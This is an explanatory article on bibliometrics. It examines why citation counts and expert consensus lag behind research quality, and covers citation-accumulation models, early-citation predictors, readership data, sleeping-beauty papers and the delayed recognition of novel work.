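# Leading and trailing indicators of research quality: why citations and expert consensus lag behind new work

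## What are leading and trailing indicators of research quality?

Indicators of research quality are measurements that universities, funders and readers use to judge research. The most familiar is the citation count, the number of later publications that refer to a work. Researchers commonly treat citation counts and agreement among experts as trailing indicators, which are measures that move only after the quality behind them has been present for some time. A leading indicator is available early and predicts a later outcome better than chance. Candidates include reviewers' scores, forecasts of whether repeating a study will give the same result, and scores for how unusual a paper is.

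The terms come from economic statistics. In late summer 1937, as the American economy slid back into recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, which statistics would best show when the recession was about to end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced a list in six weeks, as Moore recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (1983). In 1950 Moore drew up a fuller list, which sorted 21 statistics into leading, roughly coincident and lagging groups (economists say "lagging" for trailing). Share prices and the length of the factory workweek tended to turn before the economy did. Employment and industrial output turned with it, and consumer debt and bank lending rates turned afterwards.

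Moore later checked the 1950 list against the business cycles of 1948 to 1975, which had not been used to select it. In 75% of the comparisons, a statistic turned at the time expected of its group, compared with 77% in the period before 1938. Lagging statistics gave few false alarms but missed 27% of the economy's turns. Leading statistics missed only 6% but gave more false alarms, and their average lead at peaks varied widely, from 6 to 21 months. Later versions of the leading index also gave false alarms. Steinberg's *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* describes a large fall in the index in 1984 that no recession followed.

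Economists can measure leads and lags this way because they have an outside standard, whereas research has no official date at which a paper became good. For business cycles, a committee at the Bureau sets the date of each peak and trough, and anyone can count the months between that date and the turn in a given statistic. The method is partly circular because the Bureau uses several of the coincident statistics to set the dates, so, as Moore remarks, it is no surprise that they coincide with them.

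### Validity, importance, novelty and attention

There is also no single agreed definition of "good". Thelwall (2024), in *Quantitative Methods in Research Evaluation*, finds that most reviewer guidelines cover three broad dimensions: rigour, originality and significance. *Citations, Citation Indicators, and Research Quality*, a review by Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, has a similar list but separates scientific value from societal value. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out that such lists usually omit citations. Four narrower terms are more useful for questions about timing.

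Validity is whether a claim is true, or whether a result holds up when someone checks it properly. Rigour makes validity more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a careful study can still reach a wrong answer by chance. Importance is how much later knowledge or practice depends on a piece of work. Novelty is how far the work departs from existing ideas and combinations of ideas. Attention is how much people read, cite and discuss the work, whatever its merit.

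A paper can have one of these properties without the others. Traag notes in *Citation models and research evaluation* (2022) that authors who seem unaware of a retraction sometimes keep citing the retracted paper, which a journal has formally withdrawn. Such a paper gets attention even though it isn't valid. The Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone, is now so familiar that authors use the name without citing the original work, so citations understate its importance. A careful repeat of an old experiment may be valid but not novel. A result can also be important enough for a whole literature to rest on it and still turn out to be wrong.

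Anyone who calls a measure a "leading indicator" needs to say what it predicts. For example, a score that predicts which papers will collect citations is a leading indicator of attention, but it may have no bearing on which papers are right.

### What a citation count records

A citation is a reference in one document to another. Databases such as Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar count the documents that cite a work. Each document normally counts once, even if it cites the work several times. Because the databases cover different sets of publications, they give different totals for the same paper.

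The argument for treating citation totals as a sign of quality goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton argued that scientists cite the earlier results they use, so a work with more citations has been more useful to science. Bornmann and Leibel (2025) state this assumption more precisely in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, where they call a citation accurate if knowledge flowed from the cited work to the citing one.

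Many citations do not reflect influence. Bornmann and Leibel review studies that classify up to half of citations as perfunctory, meaning routine mentions that contribute nothing of substance, and up to 40% as persuasive, meaning that authors included them to strengthen a case. Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen citations, roughly 54% of which had little or no influence on the authors who made them. Authors also leave out work that did influence them. For example, Thelwall notes that when a second paper slightly improves a groundbreaking one, later researchers may cite only the improved version, which makes the original look less important than it was.

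Citation counts still carry some information. Traag notes that in the same survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues found heavily cited papers were more likely than others to have influenced the people citing them. But what a count reflects may depend on when the citations arrive. Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues (2016) argue in *Citations* that early citations mostly show involvement in current debate, whereas long-term citations can show that a claim has become part of a field's settled knowledge. Most impact studies count early citations, so on this view they measure attention at the research front more than quality.

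### Why counts need a field and a year

Raw citation counts from different fields are not comparable. In fast-moving fields, researchers cite recent articles heavily. In others, such as classics, a typical article may take decades to have its influence, and in book-based subjects the databases miss many of the citing works. Age also affects the counts, because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

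Analysts deal with age partly through a citation window, a fixed number of years after publication over which they count. With a three-year window, a 2011 article gets credit only for citations up to 2014, and a 2020 article for citations up to 2023. The price is that every later citation drops out. The other common method is field normalisation, which divides a paper's count by the average for its field and publication year:

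normalised score = C / E(C)

Here C is the paper's citation count and E(C) is the average count for papers from the same field and year. For example, a hypothetical mathematics paper with 6 citations, where the average is 3, scores 2, while a cell biology paper with 30 citations, where the average is 40, scores 0.75. The mathematics paper is more highly cited relative to its field, even though it has a fifth as many citations.

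Dividing by an average does not remove every difference. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, whose work Traag describes, tested this by taking the top 10% of all papers on normalised scores. If the method worked perfectly, that group would match the top 10% within each field, but it did not. Field boundaries are also a matter of judgement, and they affect new work in particular. Articles in fast-growing areas usually collect more citations than the average for their field, according to *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025), so papers on a fashionable topic within a broad field can score well because of the topic. Traag also makes explicit that normalisation assumes field and year affect citations but have nothing to do with quality. If one field produced better work than another, normalisation would hide it.

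### What counts as expert consensus

Expert consensus is agreement among most qualified researchers that a claim is settled. In peer review, by contrast, a few people assess a particular paper or proposal. For example, in the 2021 round of the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, 1,120 experts graded 185,594 pieces of work. Two experts initially scored each piece before a wider panel discussion. A top grade means the assessors judged a paper original, significant and rigorous, not that the field regards its conclusion as settled. A field can also settle a question through many papers, none of them outstanding.

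Both "most" and "qualified" are open to dispute. Thelwall observes that in subjects with rival schools, members of one school may, in extreme cases, consider all work from a competing school worthless. Whether a consensus exists there depends on which experts you count.

### Checking one indicator against another

Traag's central point is that researchers cannot compare citation counts with research quality itself, because quality is unobservable. Instead, they compare citations with another indicator, usually expert reviewers' scores, and hope that agreement between the two reflects a common source.

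Traag sets the argument out as a matter of causes. A measure is an indicator of quality if quality affects it, directly or through intermediate steps. Suppose that quality (Q) affects both citations (C) and expert evaluations (E). Then C and E will tend to rise and fall together. But they will also do so if something else affects both, and the journal (J) is an obvious suspect. A prestigious journal brings a paper more citations, and its name may sway reviewers as well. A correlation between C and E is therefore compatible with two quite different situations:

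- good work attracts citations and also impresses experts;
- a prestigious journal attracts citations and also impresses experts, and the quality of the individual paper adds little.

The journal may itself select for quality, which makes the two even harder to separate. Experts can't simply serve as the standard either, because reviewers of the same paper agree with each other rather poorly. In Italy's national assessment, according to Traag, reviewers agreed with citation indicators about as well as they agreed with one another.

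The argument is weaker for validity than for quality as a whole. Other researchers can repeat an experiment or check a proof, and the result is more direct evidence of whether a claim is true than any opinion. A repeat study is still an indicator, since it can fail through its own mistakes or succeed by luck, but its result does not depend on how famous the journal is.

### Delay and bias

An indicator that is wrong today may or may not become accurate with time. A delayed measure eventually does, but a biased one may never do so, because something other than quality pushes it systematically in one direction. Bornmann and Leibel add a third source of error, noise, which is the random variation in authors' decisions about what to cite.

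They illustrate such errors with a fictitious world of ten citing papers. All ten should have cited paper A, but only six did. Five should have cited paper B, but seven did. B therefore ranks above A, although twice as many papers had reason to cite A. The totals alone would not reveal the error, and even someone who knew that A was missing four citations would still have to find out why. If the citations are merely late, waiting will fix the count. If authors overlooked A at random, a larger number of citing papers would probably correct the ranking, unless citations attract further citations, in which case A's early shortfall can persist. If authors avoided A because its writers were obscure, waiting will not help as long as they keep doing so.

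Bias of this kind is well documented. Traag describes a study by Phillips and colleagues of a three-month period when the *New York Times* was not published but its editors kept selecting stories. The study compared research papers the newspaper had covered with those it would have covered, and found that coverage raised citations by 73%. In medicine, Bornmann and Leibel point to evidence that authors prefer to cite statistically significant results, which can make treatments look more effective than they are. This bias affects validity, and each new citing paper can add to it.

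Saying that citations "lag" quality therefore assumes that they eventually reflect it, not only that they arrive late. Economists can check whether an indicator lags by comparing it with dated turning points. For research there is only indirect support, such as Thelwall's finding that citation counts agree better with expert scores as articles get older. A delay would produce that pattern, but the expert scores are themselves an indicator and may share some of the same biases. It is easy to make the assumption without noticing. In a 2021 forum dispute over a theory of consciousness, for example, one participant proposed forecasting the theory's citations to shed light on whether it was true. Such a test works only to the extent that citations converge on validity, and whether they do has to be settled by evidence.

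A reader who judges research by the attention it has received so far may overlook sound work that is still ignored or trust unsound work that is already celebrated. Waiting helps more with the first error than with the second, because a neglected paper can gain citations later, while a discredited one keeps all the citations it already has and can only gain new ones more slowly.

Neglect is also hard to recognise while it lasts. A recent paper with no citations may be an overlooked discovery or a paper that nobody will ever need, and readers can't tell which from the citation count. When judging young researchers, who have few papers and citations, Traag advises starting from what is usual for comparable work and adjusting that estimate only modestly for the early numbers. The same caution makes sense when judging a single new paper.

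## How quickly do citations reveal a paper's eventual influence?

Citation counts two or three years after publication rank most papers roughly as they will rank much later, but are worse at identifying the few that will end up with the most citations. "Influence" here means a paper's eventual number of citations, which measures attention and is at best indirect evidence of importance.

### From publication to a counted citation

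Several steps have to happen before a citation is counted. Another researcher has to find the paper, see a use for it, build on it and write up the work. A journal then has to review and publish the manuscript, and a database has to index it.

These delays add up. Suppose a researcher finds a paper three months after it appears, spends a year on a follow-up experiment and three months writing it up, then waits nine months for review and publication and another month for indexing. The citation would enter the database 28 months after the original paper came out, even though the researcher saw the paper's value in month three.

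Some citations appear quickly because an author with a nearly finished manuscript can add a reference to a paper that came out last week without doing any follow-up work. The earliest citations are therefore likely to come from people who were already working on the same subject, which fits the view of Leydesdorff and colleagues that early citations mostly show involvement in current debate.

Preprints, which are manuscripts that authors post online before journal publication, can shorten the wait for citations in two ways. Readers can find the original paper sooner, and the follow-up paper that cites it can appear without waiting for review. A database that covers only journals will still miss the citation until a journal publishes the follow-up. Preprints can also make a paper seem to gather citations faster than it did. If a preprint circulates for a year before journal publication and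 the count starts from the journal date, the paper has had an extra year to attract citations compared with one that had no preprint.

The total delay varies by field. Adams (2005), in *Early citation counts correlate with accumulated impact*, found that yearly citations to UK papers in the life and physical sciences typically peak around the third year after publication. For economics journals the peak comes at about five years, according to work by McCabe and Snyder that Stern (2014) cites in *High-Ranked Social Science Journal Articles Can Be Identified from Early Citation Information*. Stern followed 8,715 economics articles from 2006 until the end of 2012. By the end of 2006 they had 1.4% of their final citation count, after one more year they had 8%, and after two they had 21.5%. The average article came out in mid-2006, so the 8% figure covers about eighteen months of citations.

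### A formula for how citations accumulate

In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) model this process using three assumptions. First, papers that already have many citations are more visible and so attract more (preferential attachment). Second, papers age as later work absorbs their ideas. Third, papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly the research community responds to them. The researchers infer fitness from the citations. It is distinct from a paper's intrinsic value, which they do not try to measure.

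In the notation of Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, the rate at which a paper gains citations is

dc/dt = λ × f(t) × (m + c)

where c is the number of citations so far, λ is fitness and f(t) is an ageing curve that rises after publication, peaks and then falls away slowly. The constant m gives every paper the same head start. Without it, a paper with no citations would have a rate of zero and could never get its first. Solving the equation for a paper that starts with no citations gives the total by time t:

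c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the time since publication, and ln t is its natural logarithm.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Here it is the share of the ageing curve that lies behind the paper at time t.
- λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers.
- μ sets the timing. It goes by the name "immediacy", but a larger μ means a slower paper.
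- σ sets how widely the citations spread out over time.
- m is the average number of references in a new paper. Wang and colleagues use 30 throughout and report that their results don't depend on the choice.

As time passes, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches m(exp(λ) − 1). This limit doesn't depend on μ or σ, so in this model the timing of a paper's citations doesn't affect its final citation count.

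Three hypothetical papers all have m = 30 and σ = 1, with time in days. Papers A and B both have λ = 2, but A has μ = 7 and B has μ = 8.5. Paper C is as fast as A (μ = 7) but has λ = 1. After two years, or 730 days, ln 730 is about 6.593, which is 0.407 below paper A's μ. Φ(−0.407) is 0.342, and multiplying by λ gives 0.684. The exponential of 0.684 is 1.98. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by m gives about 29 citations for paper A.

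| Time since publication | Paper A (λ = 2, μ = 7) | Paper B (λ = 2, μ = 8.5) | Paper C (λ = 1, μ = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 years | 90 | 11 | 30 |
| 10 years | 146 | 35 | 43 |
| 30 years | 187 | 115 | 51 |
| Eventually | 192 | 192 | 52 |

After two years, A has more than ten times as many citations as B, although both will end up with about 192. B also trails C for about twelve years, even though C's eventual total is about a quarter of B's. A hiring committee that compared B and C by citation count at any point in their first decade would wrongly rank C higher.

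Wang and colleagues call exp(μ) the "impact time", which is about three years for A and thirteen and a half for B. The name is slightly misleading, because at that point each paper has only 52 of its eventual 192 citations. Because of preferential attachment, much of the total comes in later years.

Real papers show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues took papers with λ close to 1 from *Physical Review B*, *PNAS* and *Cell*, three journals with very different citation rates. In the first two to four years the *Cell* papers were slightly ahead and the *Physical Review B* papers behind, but by year 20 their counts had largely converged. Some convergence is expected because λ is itself estimated from citation histories. A more telling result is that when they matched papers by citation count at year two, the counts later diverged.

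Slower citations can also look like falling quality. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. The impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. Yet the model's estimate of the eventual total for a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 for 1996 to 573 for 2005. Over the same period its impact time lengthened from 2.4 to 4 years, so more of the citations arrived too late to count toward the impact factor.

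### How accurate are the model's forecasts?

Wang and colleagues forecast a paper's future citations by fitting λ, μ and σ to its early citations and extending the curve. Because early counts are noisy, they forecast a range instead of a single number. They tested this on papers published in the *Physical Review* journals in the 1960s, using the first five years of citations. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers had citation counts within their forecast range. Three older growth models did far worse, underestimating citations for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations. However, even a correct forecast range can be too wide to help anyone choose between two papers.

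The following year, Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found that, overall, the model predicted long-term citations less well than the short-term count did on its own. (This is Jian Wang, not the Dashun Wang who helped create the model.) For 14.75% of papers, the fitting procedure produced a μ above 5 and a λ above 10, and the forecasts for those papers were enormously wrong. The threshold for μ makes sense only if time is measured in years, in which case a μ of 5 corresponds to an impact time of about 148 years. A λ of 10 implies some 660,000 eventual citations.

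*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, attributed the large errors to overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits random variation in a small amount of data. The formula is vulnerable to this because λ is in an exponent. With m = 30, raising λ from 2 to 3 triples the eventual total, from 192 to 573 citations. The response said that standard statistical methods prevent the problem, and that the model beat the simple approach with or without the correction.

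A test by Shen and colleagues, who include all three of the model's creators, supports part of each side's case. The uncorrected model did well on most papers, but large errors on a handful raised its average percentage error. They propose correcting it with a Bayesian prior, which pulls each paper's estimated λ towards values common among similar papers. The prior also helps with papers that have no citations yet, for which the uncorrected model sets λ to zero and forecasts that they will never be cited.

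With the prior, the model beat two statistical alternatives on all three collections of physics papers tested. Given ten years of data, its average error over the next ten years was about 8% for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. The percentage error for new citations alone would be higher, because the forecast total includes the first ten years of citations, which were already known.

The two sides also measured accuracy differently. The share of papers that fall within a forecast range doesn't depend on how far the others miss, but a few absurd forecasts can make the average error large even if most are good. Both measures matter to someone judging a single paper, because nobody can be sure beforehand that its forecast will be one of the good ones.

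Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, extended the test to 50 years. They took 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, fitted the models to the first ten years of citations and sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. For the fastest group, 36% of the sample, the best forecast was that these papers would receive no more citations. Wang and colleagues' model beat the other methods in the remaining groups and did well overall for the two fastest groups, which made up 71.5% of the papers.

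The prediction failed for the slowest group, 8% of the sample, with an average error of about 40%. These papers had received only 7% of their 50-year citations in the first two years, and their counts at that stage looked like those of other papers. Yet a paper in this group had about a 60% chance of being among the most cited 10% of the sample after 50 years.

Reia and Fontanari conclude that short-term citation counts are not useful for evaluating papers, but their data suggest a milder claim. By year ten, the slower groups already had higher median counts than the faster ones, so the counts gave some indication of eventual influence, though too late for most decisions about jobs and grants.

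Their sample also included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, about a fifth of what the journals published. Shen and colleagues set a similar limit, so these tests provide little evidence about papers with fewer early citations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot account for renewed interest caused by outside events, such as the burst of citations to old superconductivity papers after the discoveries of the 1980s, or for papers that first attract attention after decades.

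### Citation windows of one to five years

Most evaluators count citations over a short window, without using a model, and assume that the order of the papers will stay the same. Researchers test this assumption by correlating early and late counts. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a rank correlation of 1 means that both counts put the papers in exactly the same order.

In the longest test, whose results Stern reports, Jian Wang compared early citation counts with 31-year totals for papers from 1980 across all fields in Web of Science. The rank correlation rose most between the first and third years, from 0.27 to 0.75, then reached 0.87 after five years and 0.95 after ten.

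Fields differ in how soon the early citation count becomes useful. The table below shows how early counts correlate with the total at the end of the seventh calendar year. The first two rows are ordinary correlations from work by Waltman and colleagues that Stern cites. The last two are rank correlations from Stern's own data, so the two pairs are only roughly comparable.

| Field | End of publication year | One year later | Two years later |
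|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Economics | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Political science | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

These numbers are partly inflated because the final total includes the early citations. Adams avoided this overlap by comparing citations from years one and two with those from years three to ten. Stern reports that Adams's correlations ranged from 0.94 in biochemistry and biophysics to 0.62 in optics and acoustics. When Stern separated the two periods in the same way, he found correlations of 0.69 for economics and 0.72 for political science, so the overlap doesn't explain much of the result.

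Early citation counts predict later totals less well over longer periods. For economics articles from 1999, counts at the end of 2001 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with totals in 2005 but only 0.75 with totals in 2012. A citation window that is long enough to predict totals after seven years may therefore be too short to predict later ones.

The top of the ranking is harder to predict at first. Of the 87 economics articles that made up Stern's top 1% in 2012, 15 were already there at the end of 2006, 41 at the end of 2007 and 61 at the end of 2008, about two and a half years after publication. The remaining 26 were still outside the top 1%, with other articles in their place. Adams found that papers whose early citations pass a field-specific threshold usually end up in the top 1%, but noted that some papers start slowly and join it later. An exceptionally high early count is therefore a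 more reliable sign of a paper's eventual ranking than a low one.

A lack of citations is weak evidence at first. Stern estimated how many citations an uncited economics article in a journal with an impact factor of 1 would have by 2012. The estimate was about ten if the article had no citations at the end of 2006, about six if it still had none at the end of 2007, about three at the end of 2008, and one at the end of 2009. These are averages, and a few of the uncited articles will have received many more.

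A journal's impact factor can help predict a paper's influence while citations are scarce. In Stern's data, the first year's citations explained 13% of the variation in economics papers' final ranks, and adding the impact factor raised that to about 30%. Two years later, adding it raised the share by only about two percentage points. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) also combines early citations and impact factor, using them to estimate a probability distribution for each physics paper's future citation count. For a recent paper, a distribution is more informative than a single number because two papers with the same expected total can have very different chances of becoming highly cited.

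### Why groups are easier to predict than single papers

A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 between early and later citation counts still leaves a lot of room for error. In a simple linear forecast with correlation r, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the overall spread in later counts. If r is 0.72, the typical error is 69% of that spread, and even if r is 0.95, it is 31%.

Many of these errors cancel when forecasts are averaged over a group of papers. If the forecast for each paper is typically off by 20 citations and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average of 100 papers is typically off by 20/√100, or 2. Adams warns that the relationship between early and later citations applies to groups of publications and that individual articles may behave quite differently. Similarly, Stern thinks early counts could help show which departments have articles in the top 20% two or three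 years after publication.

Averaging cancels the errors only if they are independent. If a department specialises in a subject where citations come slowly, its papers will all look weak, and averaging more of them won't help. A new line of research could have the same problem, because its papers share a small audience and depend on the same follow-up work.

### Readers and social media

Researchers usually read a paper before they cite it, so reader counts should be available sooner than citation counts. The most common source is Mendeley, software for storing and organising references, where a paper's reader count is the number of users who have saved it. Thelwall (2018), in *Early Mendeley readers correlate with later citation counts*, compared reader counts within a month of publication with citations 20 months later. The correlations were moderate or strong in eight of ten fields. The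 two exceptions had the fewest articles, 18 and 36, and their estimates were very uncertain. Early reader counts also predicted later citations better than early citation counts did. However, a 20-month citation count is only an early indicator of the long-term total.

Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, followed papers for longer, using 293,538 publications from 2010 to 2012 with at least one author in Italy. They measured each paper's citations after 11 years relative to the average for the same field and year. Citations in the publication year had a correlation of only 0.39 with this measure, rising to 0.72 for citations after two years.

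Abramo and colleagues then compared three forecasts. The first used only early citations and the field, the second added the journal's impact factor, and the third also added Mendeley readers and details such as the numbers of authors, pages and references. In the publication year, the third forecast had a typical error 15% smaller than the first. The impact factor alone accounted for about half of that gain. The advantage shrank to 7% after one year, 4% after two and under 2% after six.

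In the publication year, reader counts carried slightly more weight in the forecast than citations. Two years later, citations carried almost four times as much weight as reader counts. Readership is therefore most useful in the first year or so, when there are few citations, and even then it improves the forecast only modestly. The study fitted its formulas to papers whose 11-year outcomes were already known, and all of those papers had an author in Italy, so the gains could differ for new papers from other countries.

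The evidence on social media is thinner. Abramo and colleagues had no social media data. They and Thelwall cite a 2011 study by Eysenbach, who found that articles in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* with more tweets in their first days tended to get more citations later. The study covered only one journal, and its subject makes its readers unusually likely to be online. Thelwall also cites earlier work by Brody, Harnad and Carr, who found a similar link between later citations and early downloads from arXiv, a large preprint server.

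Early mentions may also cause some of the citations they predict. The *New York Times* study described earlier found that newspaper coverage itself raised citations, and a widely shared post could do the same on a smaller scale. Early mentions can help forecast citation totals either way, but extra citations produced by publicity are not evidence that the paper was better.

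## Why does some important work go uncited for years?

Some important papers receive few citations for years because the researchers who will need them work in other fields, or because the tools and problems that will make them useful do not exist yet. Delays of several decades are rare, but shorter ones are more common, and papers that combine ideas in new ways seem especially prone to them.

In delayed recognition, a paper receives few citations for years after publication and then many. Information scientists call such a paper a "sleeping beauty", a name Anthony van Raan introduced in 2004. One example is a short note on measuring the success of predictions, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published in *Science* in 1884. According to *Sleeping Beauties of Coronavirus Research*, the note received less than one citation a year in the decades before 2000, 3.5 a year in the 2000s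 and 10.4 a year in the 2010s.

### The beauty coefficient

Early searches for sleeping beauties relied on thresholds, such as a maximum number of citations in the first ten years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a score called the beauty coefficient, B. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its publication year to its peak year:

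B = sum of [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), for t = 0, 1, 2, … p

ℓ(t) = c(0) + [c(p) − c(0)] × t/p

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, p is the year with the most citations, and ℓ(t) is the height of the line in year t. The divisor, max(1, c(t)), is the larger of 1 and that year's citations. It avoids division by zero and shrinks the gap in years when the paper received several citations. If the peak comes in the publication year, B is zero.

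Suppose a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10. The line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 0. Each gap above zero is divided by 1, so B is their sum, 20. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 citations lies exactly on the line, so its B is 0. The table adds two more hypothetical papers.

| Yearly citations | Total citations | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 20 |
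| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 22 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 0, 6, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 42 | −1.6 |

The second paper has the same gaps as the first, but its score is half as large because it gets two citations a year. The last paper's citations rise early, so they lie above the line and its score is negative.

For a paper with no citations before its peak, the sum simplifies to P(p − 1)/2, where P is the number of citations in the peak year. The score therefore depends on both the length of the delay and the height of the peak. A paper that receives its first 10 citations in year 41 scores 200, and so does one that receives its first 100 in year 5. Most people would call only the first a case of long neglect. The score also ignores citations after the peak, so it doesn't distinguish lasting use from a brief fashion.

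Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in Web of Science, covering more than a century of natural and social science. The scores showed no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%. A paper with no citations until it received ten in its eighth year would score 35 and qualify.

Chance alone does not explain the highest B scores. When the researchers shuffled citations at random among physics papers, keeping each paper's total the same, the highest score was 30. One real paper, from 1951, scored 1,722.

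A 1906 chemistry paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption, the way molecules stick to surfaces, had the highest score in the collection, 11,600. Its citations took off around 2002. A 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen ranked fourteenth, with a score of 2,258. In it, they argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Ke and colleagues date the paper's "awakening", the point where its citation curve lies farthest from the line, to 1994.

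Physicists noticed the 1935 paper when it appeared, though few cited it. Niels Bohr published a reply in the same journal within months. The paper became important because it drew attention to entanglement, a link between distant particles that physicists now study and use. Its later citations did not prove it right, and experiments have since ruled out the kind of local theory that Einstein hoped would complete quantum mechanics.

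### How rare is delayed recognition?

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, began writing about neglected discoveries in 1970 and collected cases for two decades. In 1990 he settled on a test for them, which Mir and Ausloos (2025) describe in *Forsaking your own*. A paper qualified if it had no more than ten citations by age ten and then a tenfold increase by age twenty. By 2004, however, he had become sceptical, and in "The myth of delayed recognition" he and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research attracts plenty of citations within three to five years.

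*Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* gives the numbers behind that view. In 2003 Glänzel and colleagues looked for papers from 1980 that had one or two citations in their first years and at least 100 later. They found fewer than 100 such papers. Glänzel and Garfield used a slightly different definition and found 1.3 cases per 10,000 papers.

Van Raan's definition depends on how long the quiet period lasts, how few citations the paper receives during it, and how many it receives afterwards. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) applied it to about 3.5 million physics publications. Of these, 989,205 had no citations in their first five years, and only 52 of those averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. Shortening the quiet period, allowing a few citations during it, or requiring fewer afterwards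 each produced many more cases.

Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are "not exceptional", but this is compatible with extreme delays being rare. Their evidence is that delays vary continuously, and a continuous range can still contain very few extreme cases. Van Raan also describes a continuous range from mild to extreme. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) notes that the top 0.1% of papers by beauty coefficient show a clear delay, and that this share is about ten times Glänzel and Garfield's estimate. The comparison does not show that delay is ten times as common, because the top 0.1% contains 0.1% of papers whatever their citation histories. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the formula has no thresholds, but that anyone who uses it to identify sleeping beauties still has to choose a cut-off.

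The length of a study also limits the delays it can detect. A study that followed papers from 1980 until the early 2000s could detect delays of about twenty years at most, so it could not have found a case like Freundlich's, where the delay lasted almost a century.

Whether Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition is itself an example depends on the definition. Mir and Ausloos found that it had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield. Garfield's test counts self-citations, so the article fails it. Without self-citations, which Van Raan's test excludes, the article had ten citations in 25 years and then 20 between 2007 and 2010, so Mir and Ausloos classify it as a sleeping beauty.

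By all these counts, papers rarely go almost uncited for many years and then become heavily cited. Milder delays, like those of the slowest group in Reia and Fontanari's study, are more common.

### Are novel papers recognised later?

A novel paper might take longer to attract citations because fewer people are ready to use it. The strongest tests of this classify papers by their content and then follow their citations forward. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, did this for 661,643 research articles published in 2001 across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. About 89% of papers had no such pair. They called papers that scored in the top 1% of their subject "highly novel".

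The study followed citations for 15 years and adjusted for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than non-novel papers of being in the top 1% most cited. If a comparable non-novel paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance, so the great majority of highly novel papers still miss the top group. They were also riskier, with 15% higher odds of finishing in the bottom 10% rather than the middle 80%.

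With citation windows shorter than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than non-novel ones to be among the top 1% most cited. They were ahead from the fourth year, and their lead grew as the window lengthened. Moderately novel papers, which had new journal pairs but novelty scores below the top 1%, were behind with windows shorter than five years and clearly ahead only from year nine. A university that counts citations over two years would therefore undervalue both groups.

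The design may favour novel papers because the researchers counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. They did this to exclude trivial pairs, and they checked their main results against other choices.

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, measured novelty through concepts instead of journals. They built a network of concepts for each field from 34.4 million papers from 1900 to 2020, linking two concepts when a paper first combined them. Occasionally a new link closes a loop of concepts that has no links across the middle. The researchers call the empty middle a knowledge gap.

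Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper on computing with DNA is an example. Earlier work had connected computational research on DNA to the Hamiltonian path problem, a puzzle about routes through a network, only through a chain of three other topics. Adleman linked the two directly, turning the chain into a loop. Just over two years later, another paper closed the gap by connecting DNA computing to one of the topics in between.

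Of the papers studied, 0.84% opened a gap. Kedrick and colleagues compared these papers with ones that made no new link, adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references. The gap-opening papers received 6.1% fewer citations within five years, moved ahead around year eight, and had received 31.4% more within twenty years. Papers that made a new link without opening a gap showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with 1.9% fewer citations at five years and 6.0% more at twenty.

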